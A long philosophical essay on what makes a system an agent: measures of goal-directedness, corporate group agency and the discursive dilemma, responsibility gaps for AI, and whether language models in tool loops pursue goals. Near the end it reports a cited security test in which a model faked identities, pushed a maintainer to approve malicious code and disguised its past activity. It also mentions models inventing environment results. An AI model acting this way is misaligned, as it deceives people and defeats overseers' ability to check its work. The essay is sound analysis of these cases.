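So whether to include the creation process depends on what we want to know. We need it to explain why a thermostat suits its room, or to predict what the same training method would produce elsewhere. We usually don't need it to predict whether an existing system will turn when we move its target. But if the owners of a recommender retrain it every night on the day's clicks, the creation process is still running as part of a slow feedback loop, so leaving it out would give the wrong answer.

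### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A probability of 0.87 that something is an agent expresses confidence that it is one, not the degree of its agency. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of degree called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like Orseau and colleagues, they follow Dennett in attributing goals when this helps to predict behaviour.

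They begin with a goal, in the form of a utility function U. For each level of success at U, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system except how well it does. They then pick whichever of these policies π* best predicts the system's actual policy π, and compare its predictions with those of someone who treats all options as equally likely:

MEG = max over π* of E_π [ Σ (ln π*(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/k)) ].

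Here D is a decision with k options, the sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Their example has no ice, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse observes where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A model that gives each direction a probability of 50% scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

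MEG doesn't change if we double every utility, and it is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because always failing is as unlikely by chance as always succeeding. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. If we don't know the goal, we can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. These functions should be about outcomes, since any fixed policy gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

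They tried the measure on a simulated four-by-ten grid, where a program has to get from one corner to another without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the goal that its rewards specified. When they enlarged the target from one square to two, three and four, the optimal policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they measured without specifying a goal, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the program always headed for the nearest part of the target and so seemed to have a narrower goal.

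MEG fell steeply, to 2.4, for a policy that departed from the best move with a probability setting of only 0.1. This is probably because MEG's model policies make most of their mistakes where mistakes do little harm, whereas random errors are as common beside the cliff as elsewhere. A low score for a goal may therefore reflect errors that don't fit the model rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

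A thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm has the same structure as the mouse that never misses. If cold and warm are equally likely, it also scores 0.69. MEG's treatment of simple reactive systems is therefore closer to that of Orseau and colleagues than to that of Kenton and colleagues. A frozen mouse and a learning mouse would also have the same MEG until something changed, because MEG measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour under the observed conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also calculating MEG under interventions, which would combine the two approaches, but they leave that to future work.

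All of these methods depend on the choice of variables, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes there can be no objective measure of goal-directedness. A different refinement is to measure how hard a system tries separately from how well it does. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that accounts for a system's relevant capabilities, and found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably distinct from performance.

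Suppose two mice both reach the cheese 80% of the time. One has a bad leg and can't do any better, while the other never misses when it is hungry. MEG is 0.19 for both, although only the lame mouse is doing all it can. A measure that allows for capability should rank the lame mouse higher, provided we can find out what the other is capable of. That may be difficult, because a mouse that never makes the effort looks just like one that can't do better.

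## Organisations as agents

A company is harder to experiment on than a mouse, but its internal workings are easier to study because its staff write down much of what goes on there. It has no single mind, and no body unless we count its buildings and machines, which it could sell. If it is an agent, it is probably the strongest everyday case of agency without human form. But unlike the robot and the thermostat, a company is made up of people with goals of their own, so someone can accept everything said so far about feedback and goal states and still insist that the people do all the acting.

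A group agent is an organised group that itself holds goals and representations and acts on them. Hardly anyone claims that every collection of people is one. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, excludes the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because crediting them with a common goal would explain nothing. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because the individuals remain the agents even though they act together and may share an intention. An account of group agency therefore has to explain what organisation can add to a set of people with a shared purpose.

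### A chart and some rules

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French proposed that a company has, in addition to its members, what he called a corporate internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of positions, showing who reports to whom and who may decide what, and rules for recognising when an act by people in those positions counts as a decision of the company. If five of the nine directors vote at a properly called meeting to close a factory, their votes count as the company's decision, just as pushing a piece of wood across a chessboard counts as moving a bishop if it is the player's turn. One director's private decision to close the factory does not count.

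The rules also include the company's established policies. French held that when a decision follows the proper procedure and carries out such a policy, the company has acted intentionally and for its own reasons. These need not be the reasons of the people who voted. For example, one director may have wanted to close the factory because he disliked its manager.

Suppose a customer rings a kettle company to say the handle came off her kettle. A clerk records the call under a code for handles. On Monday a program counts the codes and finds 24 such calls for 40,000 kettles sold, or 6 per 10,000. Under the company's rules, any fault above 5 per 10,000 goes to a product committee, so an engineer tests some of the broken kettles and writes a report. Company policy is to recall a product if and only if the fault could injure someone and customers can't repair it themselves. The committee votes that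 both conditions hold. Its decision goes to the warehouse, which stops the lorries, and to the press office, which writes to the shops. On later Mondays, the count shows whether the calls have stopped.

This company meets List and Pettit's definition of an agent. The count represents how many handles are breaking, and the policy and the threshold specify how things should be. The lorries and the letters are action channels, and the later calls are feedback. No single person has to keep the whole process in mind. The clerk may not know that there is a threshold, and the committee has never spoken to the customer. We can also alter the company's goal, much as an engineer could alter the robot's. If somebody raises the threshold from 5 to 10, the same staff, with the same opinions about kettles, will go on selling them.

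French's account runs into difficulty when the official chart is wrong. In some companies the managing director settles things over lunch and the committee votes accordingly. The organisational view avoids this difficulty because it concerns how information actually flows, including through informal conversations. But on this view, a particular company may not be much of an agent. If the director ignores the reports, makes all the decisions himself and uses the committee only to approve them, the company resembles Peacocke's remote-controlled puppet, with the director as its controller.

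### When the majority contradicts itself

A committee can reach inconsistent judgements even if each of its members is consistent. Let p be the claim that the loose handle could injure someone, and q the claim that customers can't repair it. Under the policy, the company should recall the kettles if "p and q" is true. Suppose the committee's three members disagree as follows.

| | p | q | p and q (recall) |
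|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Sales manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a committee can accept p, and a majority can accept q, while a majority rejects "p and q". List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose the committee's policy is to stop selling kettles that are dangerous and that customers can't repair. If it acted on all three majorities, it would announce that its kettles were dangerous and that customers couldn't repair them, but leave them on sale.

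Ordinary opinions can produce this result. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on p and q, independently of the others, 6 of the 64 equally likely committees (about 9%) would contradict themselves in this way. For very large groups the figure approaches 25%, because each premise has an even chance of a majority, so both get one about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the members accept both, too few for a majority.

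The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises, p and q, and deriving the conclusion from the results. It then recalls the kettles, although two of its three members think that it shouldn't. If there were a third condition and each member rejected a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, and the committee would recall the kettles even though every member opposed it. The members could instead vote directly on the recall and keep the kettles on sale, but then they couldn't consistently tell a customer which condition had failed.

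List and Pettit infer that a group cannot in general be rational if it forms its attitude on each issue simply from what its members think about that issue. This difficulty is not limited to majority voting, and they cite theorems showing that similar methods share it. Irina Spiegel (2026) quotes their conclusion that a group agent "has to develop a mind of its own" in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, a paper critical of their view.

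List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, which means that the group could not have had different attitudes unless the members had contributed something different. Under the premise-based procedure, the members' votes on p and q settle whether there is a recall. Their opinions on the recall itself are neither necessary nor sufficient to settle this. If the lawyer and the sales manager each rejected both premises, opinion on the recall would still be one in favour and two against, but this time there would be no recall. List and Pettit call the group's attitude to the conclusion autonomous because it depends on the members' votes on the premises and not on what they think of the conclusion.

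The procedure also gives the sales manager a reason to lie. He believes customers can't repair the handle, but he is against a recall, so he votes against q. q fails by two votes to one, and the kettles stay on sale. To explain that decision we have to mention his private aim, and a critic can use such cases to argue that the interesting explanations are always about the members. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, challenges List and Pettit's realism and asks whether group agency is just a fiction.

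If members vote tactically whenever it suits them, the company will follow its recall policy only when they want the result, and we should hesitate to say that the company has the goal the policy describes. This is a reason to look at how a particular committee works. A committee that makes its members give evidence for their votes leaves less room for tactical voting, because the sales manager would have to explain how a customer could mend the handle.

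### Markets and traffic jams

A group's behaviour can look purposeful even when the group is not an agent. In Pettit's examples, a market can look as if it is trying to keep a city supplied with bread, and traffic that blocks an ambulance can look as if the drivers are trying to stop it. Pettit doesn't count either as an agent, because the pattern of behaviour lasts only while individuals' motives happen to produce it.

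Unlike the traffic, a company can restore its pursuit of a goal when a member's motives change. If the drivers hear the siren and want to help, they squeeze to the side, the ambulance gets through, and nothing in the traffic acts to close the gap again. But if the clerk at the kettle company gets bored and stops recording calls, a supervisor notices that Monday's count is blank, speaks to her and, if that doesn't help, gives the job to somebody else. This ability to recover is the internal robustness that Pettit requires of his robot.

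The market is a harder example because it has feedback. When bread runs short, its price rises, bakers bake more and the shortage shrinks. But no part of the market specifies how much bread the city should have. If half the customers lose their jobs and can't pay, the market settles at a lower supply, and nothing registers this as an error. In this respect it is like the room with constant heating, which returned to whatever temperature the weather allowed. A government office that set a target for bread and bought flour until the city reached it would be a much better candidate for agency.

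### Groups that can give their word

Pettit concludes that we recognise groups as agents through their capacity to speak and to keep commitments. He distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, the authorising of a voice, the construction of that voice and a capacity for commitment. The kettle committee shows why authorising a voice is not enough. If its members let the majority speak for the group, the group would assert p, assert q and deny that both were true. Nobody could rely on such a voice, so the members have to construct a consistent one, for instance by adopting the premise-based procedure.

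Pettit's bottle-righting robot is an agent even though it never says anything. His conclusion about speech is about groups, so it doesn't refute the view that a goal, information and the right organisation are enough for agency. Groups are a special case because what they do can always be explained instead as individuals acting for their own reasons. We have good reason to reject that explanation if a group makes a promise and its members act to keep it, including those who voted against making it.

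A group's voice can provide this evidence only if it is connected to the rest of the organisation. Suppose the press office promises every kettle owner a refund by Friday. If the promise reaches the accounts department and changes what it pays out, the company can keep its word. If the press office writes whatever sounds reassuring and accounts never hears about it, the promise has no effect on what the company does. Pettit's requirement therefore narrows the organisational view, because a group must be organised so that what it says affects what it does.

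Requiring an agent to speak for itself to outsiders may define agency too narrowly. A smuggling ring might gather information, assign tasks and replace anyone the police catch without ever speaking to outsiders in its own name. Its members need some way to find out what it has decided, but it needn't make promises to anyone else. It still seems to be an agent. Being able to answer to others is closer to what distinguishes persons from other agents.

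There is also a puzzle about how a group becomes an agent. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that, on Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But it is hard to see how a group could undertake anything before it was an agent. A natural solution is to let the individuals take the first step. Three founders, acting together as individuals like List's villagers, can sign a document that sets out how their company will make decisions. Once they follow the document, the company exists and can amend it. Some groups gradually start reasoning together without anyone signing anything, but in those cases it isn't obvious that there was an undertaking to explain.

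### The objection that only members act

A company can act only when some person types, signs or lifts something, and many individualists conclude that the person is the only agent involved. On one version of this view, an act belongs to whoever intended it and carried it out by moving a body under their direct control. The kettle company's warehouse staff can meet this condition, but the company can't because it has no such body.

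Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that a core argument for separate corporate moral agents rests on an elementary mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A choir can be loud although none of its singers is, but this doesn't mean that there is an additional, loud singer. An individualist can likewise say that when the committee recalls kettles against the wishes of most of its members, the result may be surprising, but it doesn't reveal an additional agent who wanted the recall.

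The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks the group is something over and above its organised members. But a defender of group agency can identify the agent with the choir. The choir really is loud, and it is also an agent if it meets the conditions for being one. A choir's loudness is also mostly the sum of its singers' loudness, whereas the recall depended on how the committee combined its members' votes. The same three people with the same opinions would have left the kettles on sale if they had voted on the conclusion.

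Spiegel's version of individualism draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. People who hunt an antelope together share an aim and each take on a role in achieving it, whereas people who run to the same shelter in a storm each just want to keep dry. Tomasello thinks that chimpanzees hunting monkeys are more like the people in the storm, because each wants the prey for itself. In his account, humans first cooperated in small groups whose members knew one another, and much later in large groups, where strangers could rely on shared conventions. Spiegel argues that such theories explain collective behaviour by how individuals synchronise their intentions. It may be convenient to talk about the group's own intentions, but doing so doesn't show that a group agent exists.

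She compares this with the theory of gases. The laws of thermodynamics are much simpler to use than a description of every particle, but they reduce to the statistical mechanics of the particles. The analogy can also support the other side, because physicists who explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules don't conclude that the gas has no temperature. A company's goals might likewise be real even if we could explain them completely by what its members do.

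Spiegel also objects that List and Pettit assume a group agent when the votes conflict, instead of admitting that the members have failed to form a group. One could also relax the conditions on voting until they produced a result the majority would accept. Both responses are possible, but 40,000 kettles would still be in people's kitchens, and what happened to them would depend on which procedure the committee used. The lawyer and the sales manager may accept a recall they voted against because they accept the procedure. Their acceptance explains why they cooperate, but we also need the procedure to explain why they are carrying out a recall.

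List argues that group agents are real because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. If we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, just as we have reason to think gravity and electromagnetic fields are real. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

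The dispute is over the word "indispensable". Spiegel expects that AI-assisted anthropological research may make it possible to describe more and more collective behaviour in terms of individuals. Such a description of the kettle company would have to include the threshold of 5 per 10,000 and the recall policy, even if it presented them as shared habits of the staff, because without them nobody could predict the effect of one more complaint. The individualist would then have described the organisation in full and would only be refusing to call it an agent. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, since List also maintains, in *Group agency and social ontology*, that group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

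A more moderate critic can accept that some groups are agents and still deny that the company acted in a particular case. If a dozen managers and engineers conspire to falsify a safety test, they may be well enough organised to count as a group agent, but thousands of their colleagues know nothing about it. Defenders of an organisational view must therefore trace which reports, instructions and checks led to the false result, and the agent may turn out to be a department rather than the whole company.

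### Harm that nobody answers for

In 1987, the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level and had terrible safety procedures, but List, who takes the example from Pettit, says that nobody bore as much legal responsibility as seemed appropriate. List calls this a responsibility gap. He adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap arises when a merely minimal agent, one that we don't treat as responsible, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, although a normal human being who had done it would have been.

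List argues that treating the company as responsible might have closed the gap, for instance through sanctions against its assets or its licence to operate. Spiegel questions who would bear such sanctions. When a US authority fined Facebook about five billion dollars for privacy violations, she points out, the penalty may have hurt employees who knew nothing about the violations but could lose their jobs when profits drop. She also argues that our need for somebody to punish doesn't show that a group agent exists. She is right about that, and the case for a company's agency has to rest on how the company works. But if it is an agent, the harm to innocent employees bears on which sanction to choose.

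AI systems may leave the same kind of gap. List thinks that organised groups and sufficiently autonomous AI systems both meet the conditions for intentional agency, and he suggests that group agents can even be regarded as AI systems that run on social instead of electronic hardware. But a group consists of its members, whose actions determine what it does, whereas the people who design or operate an AI system normally only influence it causally, and it may go on acting without them.

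In both cases, List would hold people responsible only for their own part in the action, whether they carried it out knowingly and willingly, authorised it, or designed the system. Together, these responsibilities may add up to less than we would assign to a person who had done the same thing. He compares a system's designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but don't normally answer for what those children do as adults.

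The comparison is a little generous to designers, because they can test a product before selling it and withdraw it afterwards. List does not excuse them merely because they couldn't predict what a system would do. He disagrees with Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines cannot be responsible for behaviour they are in principle unable to predict. Someone who releases an unpredictable dog in a playground is to blame partly because it is unpredictable. The difficult cases are those in which everyone took reasonable care and had good reason to use the system, but it still caused serious harm.

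List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability. In his sense, a moral agent can make normative judgements and respond to them, has access to the relevant information and controls what it does. Moral agency therefore requires much more than the agency of a bottle-righting robot. For systems that are not moral agents, he proposes liability-transfer arrangements, under which a person or company accepts legal responsibility in advance for harms beyond those for which they are morally responsible.

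*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, rejects both conditions. Moral AI may be technically impossible, and requiring it could keep useful systems out of hospitals, where misdiagnosis is common even in the best healthcare systems. Regulators can monitor a program that makes better diagnoses and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, whether or not it can reason about right and wrong.

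The reply objects that transferring liability creates too much responsibility. A gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, so whoever is made liable for everything bears a burden that, by assumption, they don't deserve. In a company, some people have agreed to such a role, and their positions make them plausible candidates for it. When an AI system keeps changing after its sale, the programmers lose contact with it, the hospital can't notice every change, and nobody seems an obvious choice. A condition of selling such a system could be that the developer accepts liability. The reply answers that List would still have to say who could fairly accept it, and that if it is the developer's company, this is just ordinary corporate responsibility.

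That criticism of the parallel is fair, because the AI system's own agency then plays no part in deciding who pays. It is less clear that strict liability would be unfair to a company that knew the terms beforehand and could raise its price or decline to sell.

The reply instead proposes no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without making anyone liable. How well this would work depends on how the premiums are set. Suppose a diagnostic program has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 million of harm, and a £5,000 safety check would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The check prevents £8,000 of expected harm, so a liable developer would have a reason to pay for it. A developer who paid a flat premium of £10,000 would save £5,000 by skipping the check. If the premium matched the risk, the check would lower it to £2,000 and restore the incentive. Patients would be compensated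 under any of these schemes, but under the insurance nobody would be held responsible for the mistake, which was the original problem with the ferry.

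## Language models alone and language models in a loop

A language model can write "I have fixed the fault" whether or not anything connects the model to the fault, just as the kettle company's press office could promise refunds that the accounts department never heard about. Systems organised very differently can produce the same human-like sentences, so it is hard to recognise whether a language model is an agent.

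A language model takes a text, divided into short pieces called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, then usually train it further to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. After that they normally freeze its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.

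### One model, three arrangements

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club has a small program that adds up subscriptions, and its total is £12 too high. She asks a language model for help.

In the first arrangement, the model writes a single reply containing a corrected program. It reads each token it has produced before producing the next, so it can correct an early mistake later in the reply. But it receives no feedback from outside the text, so if the new total is also wrong, nothing in this arrangement detects the error. The model can act only through the treasurer, who may not follow its advice.

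In the second case, the treasurer can reply to the model. She runs the new program and reports that the total is now £12 too low. The software sends the model the whole conversation, including her latest message, so the next reply can take account of what has already failed. This is a feedback loop, but the treasurer is part of it, so the work stops when she stops replying.

In the third, the software also gives the model tools. When the model writes a command in an agreed form, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model can now open the file, change a line, run the program, read the total and try again. It can also store notes in another file. The treasurer can go to lunch and may find the right total when she comes back.

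| Arrangement | Information flows | Feedback | Action channels | What the arrangement supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | From the request to the reply | Only the model's own text | The reader | Output that depends on the request |
| Conversation with memory | Also from earlier messages and the user's reports | Through the user | The reader, repeatedly | A record of progress, and correction with the user's help |
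| Loop with tools | Also from files, notes and program results | Directly from the results | Files and programs | Correction without the user |

We can't always tell from the text which arrangement produced it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested models on stacking simulated blocks, but left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Those models frequently made up the environment's responses. A transcript with invented results may read like one from the third arrangement, but invented results can't correct the model's mistakes.

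A model with tools, memory and feedback can still lose its goal, for example if the text grows too long and the software drops the treasurer's original request. For this reason, Ferreira argues in the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) that agency is a property of how the components are organised. He adds that most current systems start work only when a request, a schedule or some other outside event activates them, and don't decide whether anything needs doing. He allows that such systems can still meet his minimum conditions for an agent.

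### Functional agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adapt the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* to such systems. In their terms, a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

1. It generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
2. It has an outcome model, which represents how actions relate to outcomes.
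3. It adapts when that relation changes, so that it does at least as well as before at reaching the objective.

Each condition comes in degrees. An outcome model may contain only associations (what tends to go with what), or it may also contain interventions (what will happen if the system does this) or counterfactuals (what would have happened if it had done something else). Adaptation may be contextual, which leaves the parameters unchanged, parametric, which changes them, or reflective, in which the system reconsiders its whole approach.

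| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | From the current reading | None | None |
| Driverless car | From an estimate of its situation | Interventions | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | From an estimate of the object's position | Interventions | Parametric |
| Language model | From the conversation so far | Associations | Contextual |
| Human being | From flexible knowledge and beliefs | Counterfactuals | Reflective |

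The entry for the language model's outcome model is puzzling. Miehling and colleagues explain that the model contains correlations between prompts and responses, but a response is the model's action, not the result of that action. In the treasurer's first arrangement, it is doubtful whether the second condition holds, unless the model learned enough during training about the effects of changing programs. In the third arrangement, the text comes to include actions paired with their results, for example that changing line 14 lowered the total by £24. The model then has information about outcomes, although it may still use that information badly.

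The grade for a model on its own therefore doesn't determine the grade for the loop. Miehling and colleagues would agree, because their main claim is that a whole system can have more functional agency than any of its parts. They count tools, for instance, as having no agency of their own.

### The model, the program or everyone involved

If there is an agent in the tennis club's affairs, it could be the model, the running program, or the whole arrangement, including the treasurer. The model, strictly speaking, is a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Two runs of the same file may be helping one person sell a house and another negotiate a lower price. The file contains skills and tendencies that both runs use, but neither person's goal.

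A running program has its own text, notes and tools, so it can store a goal and a record of its progress. Whether it can pursue the goal without its user depends on how it is set up. In the conversation, nothing corrects the total once the treasurer leaves, so the smallest system that corrects its own errors includes her. It is natural to call her the agent and the model her tool, as with the driver and the crane. In the loop, the running program continues to correct errors without her, so it is a candidate for agency by itself.

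The goal still came from her. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) note that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, which can form only sub-goals and plans, whereas natural agents also change their final goals. They treat autonomy as one of seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning, that an agent may have to different degrees. On their account, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some claim to be an agent.

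When models do choose their own goals, they don't choose as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most of the models exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly poorly, and runs of the same model varied little. This is a reason not to substitute a model for a person who is choosing what to do. It is less relevant to whether the treasurer's program is pursuing the goal she gave it.

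### Ability and effort

Everitt and colleagues separate effort from ability by measuring a model's abilities first. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model may measure as often as it likes. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose that a model's accuracy in a separate measuring task implies that it could average 17.4 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm. Then

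GD = (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

A model that measures badly but makes the most of its measurements scores 1.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. At least three of its readings, those above 10 cm, were too high.

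Everitt and colleagues mention that the models may have underperformed because developers trained them to keep their outputs short or finish promptly. In that case, the models would be trading one goal against another. The method also assumes that a small task demands less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model also underperforms on the small task used to measure its ability, the researchers will underestimate that ability and overestimate the model's goal-directedness.

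They also tested something closer to the disturbances in premise 1. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more. All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and later ones seem considerably better at keeping a goal.

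### Keeping a goal under pressure

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that managed a simulated share portfolio. The models had standing instructions to maximise profit, but messages during the simulation pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The paper measured drift on a scale from 0 to 1, which for a fully invested portfolio is the share of the money in the wrong stocks. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at or near zero for 30 steps.

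Newer models then took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Their instructions were still to maximise profit, but the text now included a long record of actions that departed from that goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had resisted the pressure before, mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The models that continued the drift seem to have been at least partly continuing a pattern in the text.

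In another experiment, the same model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its standing instructions to minimising emissions. This is like changing the bottle-righting robot's specification from "upright" to "lying down". The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B consistently failed to switch, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, though Claude usually switched with reasoning.

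The failures in this second experiment are harder to interpret because no new message announced the change. A model that continues with its old goal may be imitating its own past behaviour or holding firmly to a goal it has had for 15 steps. The takeover experiment is better evidence of imitation because its instructions favoured profit from the start.

### Can frozen parameters adapt?

By the standard of Kenton and colleagues, a policy frozen after training generally isn't an agent, because it can't change when its actions start to have different effects. A language model's parameters are frozen, but the text it has read so far still affects what it does next. Suppose someone swaps two of the treasurer's tools, so that "undo" saves the file and "save" undoes the last change. After a couple of surprising results appear in the text, a capable model may start to use each command for the other's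 purpose.

Whether this is a new policy depends on how we describe it. If a policy is a rule from the whole text to the next action, the rule stayed the same and only its input grew. If the morning's text helps determine the afternoon's rule, the rule changed. MacDermott and colleagues raise a general objection of this kind to the test in *Discovering Agents*. One can write the same causal model with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other.

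So the objection from frozen parameters fails if the criterion is whether the system recovers when its actions have different effects. But adaptation within a conversation works only for changes that leave traces in the text, and only if the model uses them. The next conversation starts from the same parameters, and the model will confuse the two commands again unless the program kept a note. The adaptation therefore belongs to the running program rather than to the model. Responding to the text can also make matters worse, as when Qwen3-235B picked up GPT-4o-mini's bad habits.

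### Imitation and pursuit

Human writing is full of people who make plans, meet obstacles and try again. A sceptic can argue that a model trained to continue such writing will produce the words and commands of someone pursuing a goal without pursuing one itself, much as a film of a man running for a train reproduces his movements.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides some support for this. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were coherent enough to predict about 94% of further choices. They then gave each model writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. In decided comparisons, work done for an outcome the model had ranked high beat work for one it had ranked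 low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better, because an instruction to make a serious effort produced the better work 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund also made some difference, since work done for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. But the preferences the models expressed in the choice task didn't guide their work, and a preference that affects only answers about preferences is hardly a goal. This counts against inferring a model's goals from what it says it prefers. The models may still have been pursuing the tasks they were given, and the effect of the effort instruction suggests that the tasks did guide them.

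To separate imitation from pursuit, we need cases in which the familiar continuation and the effective action differ. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes one such case. The model GPT-OSS-20B moved one step at a time through a maze that it received as text. It did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the maze. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model was pursuing the exit fairly well, but it also showed some habits from its training.

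They also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal state. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map. These moves may be mistakes about where things are, like the gripper closing on the spot where the bottle used to be. But altering the internal state rarely changed the model's moves, so the map may not have guided them.

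Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* that an internal state guides action. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) that carry information about the next job before the model starts writing it. When they copied the output of these heads from a Python run into a C++ run, the model wrote the job from the Python run in C++ up to 96% of the time. The tokens differed between the two languages, so the heads can't simply have been carrying the wording.

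A model of this kind cannot keep passing one internal state forward through a long reply. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it rereads the instructions, compares them with the progress visible in the text, and does what remains. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read in the instructions, the model switched to the other job about 94% of the time. The evidence for the comparison step is weaker, since transplanting the part of the state that seemed to carry information about progress produced the predicted job 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

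If the researchers are right, even a model writing one reply can have something like the goal state and comparison that List and Pettit require, and so differs from Block's lookup table. They note that some theories require one continuously maintained state, which this model lacks. That requirement seems too strict, because a shopper who checks her list in every aisle is still pursuing what is on it. A more serious limitation is that models of this size did not reliably overcome obstacles planted in the text, so they had something like a goal state without much of the robustness we expect of an agent.

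More capable systems may have more agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cyber-security test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to the report, the model invented several identities and tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that the model was forming its own goals in service of the one it had been given. A sceptic might reply that it was acting out a story, since stories about scheming machines are common in the training data. Researchers could test this by repeating the exercise with the code already approved. The model should stop deceiving people if its aim was to get the code approved, but might carry on if it was acting out a story.

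### One agent or many

Developers often divide a job among several running programs. Suppose one program plans the repair of all the tennis club's accounts, three others each repair a part, and a fifth runs the tests and sends back whatever fails. All five may use the same model, but that doesn't make them one agent. Ten thousand separate conversations also share a model, and their replies will often agree without any information passing between them, as two thermometers in one room do.

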